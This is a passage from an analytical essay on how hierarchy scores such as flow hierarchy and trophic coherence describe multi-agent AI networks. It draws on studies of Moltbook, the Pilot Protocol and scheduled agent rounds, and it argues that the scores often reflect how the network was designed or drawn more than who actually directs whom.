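The clearest evidence that nobody was in charge is a failed eight-step calculation. One step produced an unrounded tax figure, and the next was supposed to round everything at the end. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten because one agent handled both steps. Teams of eight split the steps between two agents and failed all ten times. In this case Destefanis and Aste did read the transcripts, and found that the agents had discussed rounding in every run without settling it. Nobody had the authority to decide, so a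 hierarchy score near 0 would describe such a team correctly.

### Moltbook, where loops are scarce

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. The agents don't assign each other work, so there is no chain of command for a hierarchy score to detect.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days of activity, with a link from each commenter to the author of the post or comment it answered. The network has 5,981 agents, 70,145 links and a reciprocity of 0.197, compared with the 0.30 to 0.70 that Holtz cites for some human social networks. The links join 63,246 different pairs, so 6,899 pairs are linked in both directions and at least 13,798 links lie on cycles. Flow hierarchy is therefore at most 0.803. It could be much lower, because longer cycles may include many of the other links.

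*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 days and reports a reciprocity of just 0.0095 among 109,032 links between 14,067 accounts. It also counts strongly connected components, which gives upper and lower bounds on flow hierarchy. The largest of the 11,504 components contains 18.2% of the accounts, or about 2,560. A component of that size needs at least 2,560 internal links, so flow hierarchy is at most 0.977. The network has nine separate pieces when link direction is ignored. Joining 11,504 components into nine pieces takes at least 11,495 links between components, so flow hierarchy is at least 0.105.

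The range is wide because the published figures don't include the number of links inside the largest component. We can estimate orderability, the share of nodes on no cycle, much more precisely. It is about 0.82, because nearly every account outside the largest component forms a component of its own.

Part of the gap in reciprocity between the two studies probably comes from replies. Price and colleagues could collect only comments made directly on posts, so their network leaves out a post author's answers to those comments, which Holtz's network includes. The studies also cover different periods, and Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, so replies may not explain the whole gap.

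Other studies of Moltbook also found little two-way contact. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, analysed a network of 17,417 accounts and 161,320 links, including replies to comments. Patterns with mutual links were rarer than in random networks that preserved each account's numbers of incoming and outgoing links. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit and found that the pattern of one user commenting on two others without a reply from either was much more prominent on Moltbook.

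Loops are scarce largely because most accounts only post or only comment. In the data from Price and colleagues, 41% of accounts only posted and 32% only commented. An account that only posts has no outgoing links, and one that only comments has no incoming links, so neither can be part of a loop. The busiest comment-only account left 2,480 comments, and if links stood for instructions, it would rank above everyone whose posts it commented on.

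Price and colleagues call the structure predominantly hierarchical, meaning that attention flows from many commenters to a smaller set of authors. This describes attention reasonably well, but it doesn't show who directs whom. They also caution that weak account checks made it impossible to tell which accounts people operated.

### Scores that follow from the design

Some agent networks have the same hierarchy score whatever the agents do. Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, studied 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a system that lets two agents communicate only after both agree to trust each other. Every trust link therefore runs both ways. Drawing each of the 1,567 links between different agents as a pair of arrows would put all 3,134 arrows on cycles and make both hierarchy scores 0. These loops represent mutual permission to talk, so an agent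 that gave orders to all its contacts would have the same links as one that took orders from them.

Other systems rule out loops. In *MOC*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) don't allow the links within one round of work to form a cycle, so each agent runs only after it has received everything it needs. They call this a common choice in systems that run agents in a planned order. Both scores are 1 for any round that has links but no cycles.

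A perfect hierarchy score here reflects the order in which the agents run. Each link carries an agent's answer to an agent that runs later, so the agent at the top is one that runs early. The agent that combines the answers into the final result is at the bottom. Whoever planned the order may have the most control but might not appear in the graph.

When agents run more than once, the score can also depend on how the analyst draws the rounds. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and the last one's answer goes back to the first for a second round. A graph that merges the two rounds is a ring and scores 0. If the analyst draws each agent twice, once per round, the graph has no cycle and scores 1.

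Guan and colleagues propose a method that lets an agent read answers from two or more steps back in addition to those it receives directly. These extra links skip levels, so they lower trophic coherence but leave flow hierarchy at 1.

| Network | What a link records | Flow hierarchy, derived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead and five workers, delegations and results | A task or its result | 0 |
| Same team, delegations only | A task | 1 |
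| Eight equals, distributed task, all contacts | At least one message | 0 with 50 or more links |
| Same teams, repeated contacts only | At least two messages | At most about 0.37 |
| Eight equals, chained task, repeated contacts only | At least two messages | At most about 0.5 |
| Moltbook, first three and a half days | A comment or reply | At most 0.803 |
| Moltbook, first 12 days | A comment on a post | Between 0.105 and 0.977 |
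| Pilot Protocol | Mutual permission to communicate | 0 |
| One round without cycles | An answer passed on | 1 |

The team with the most explicit chain of command scores 0 before filtering, while Moltbook, which has none, may score close to 1.

### Adding loops on purpose

None of these studies added return links to a one-way team to test whether the hierarchy score would fall while control stayed the same. The closest is the comparison of teams with and without the messaging tool, but each worker's result already went back to the lead, so the score was 0 even without the tool. The comparison does show that more upward messages need not improve the work, since the all-Sol teams did about equally well with or without the tool and the all-Luna teams did worse with it.

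A direct test would start with teams in which a lead assigns work and the workers save their results to a shared folder without sending messages. Workers in some teams would then also have to acknowledge every assignment, which would lower the message graph's hierarchy score from 1 to 0. Researchers could check whether control had changed by giving the lead and a worker conflicting plans and recording whose plan the team followed.
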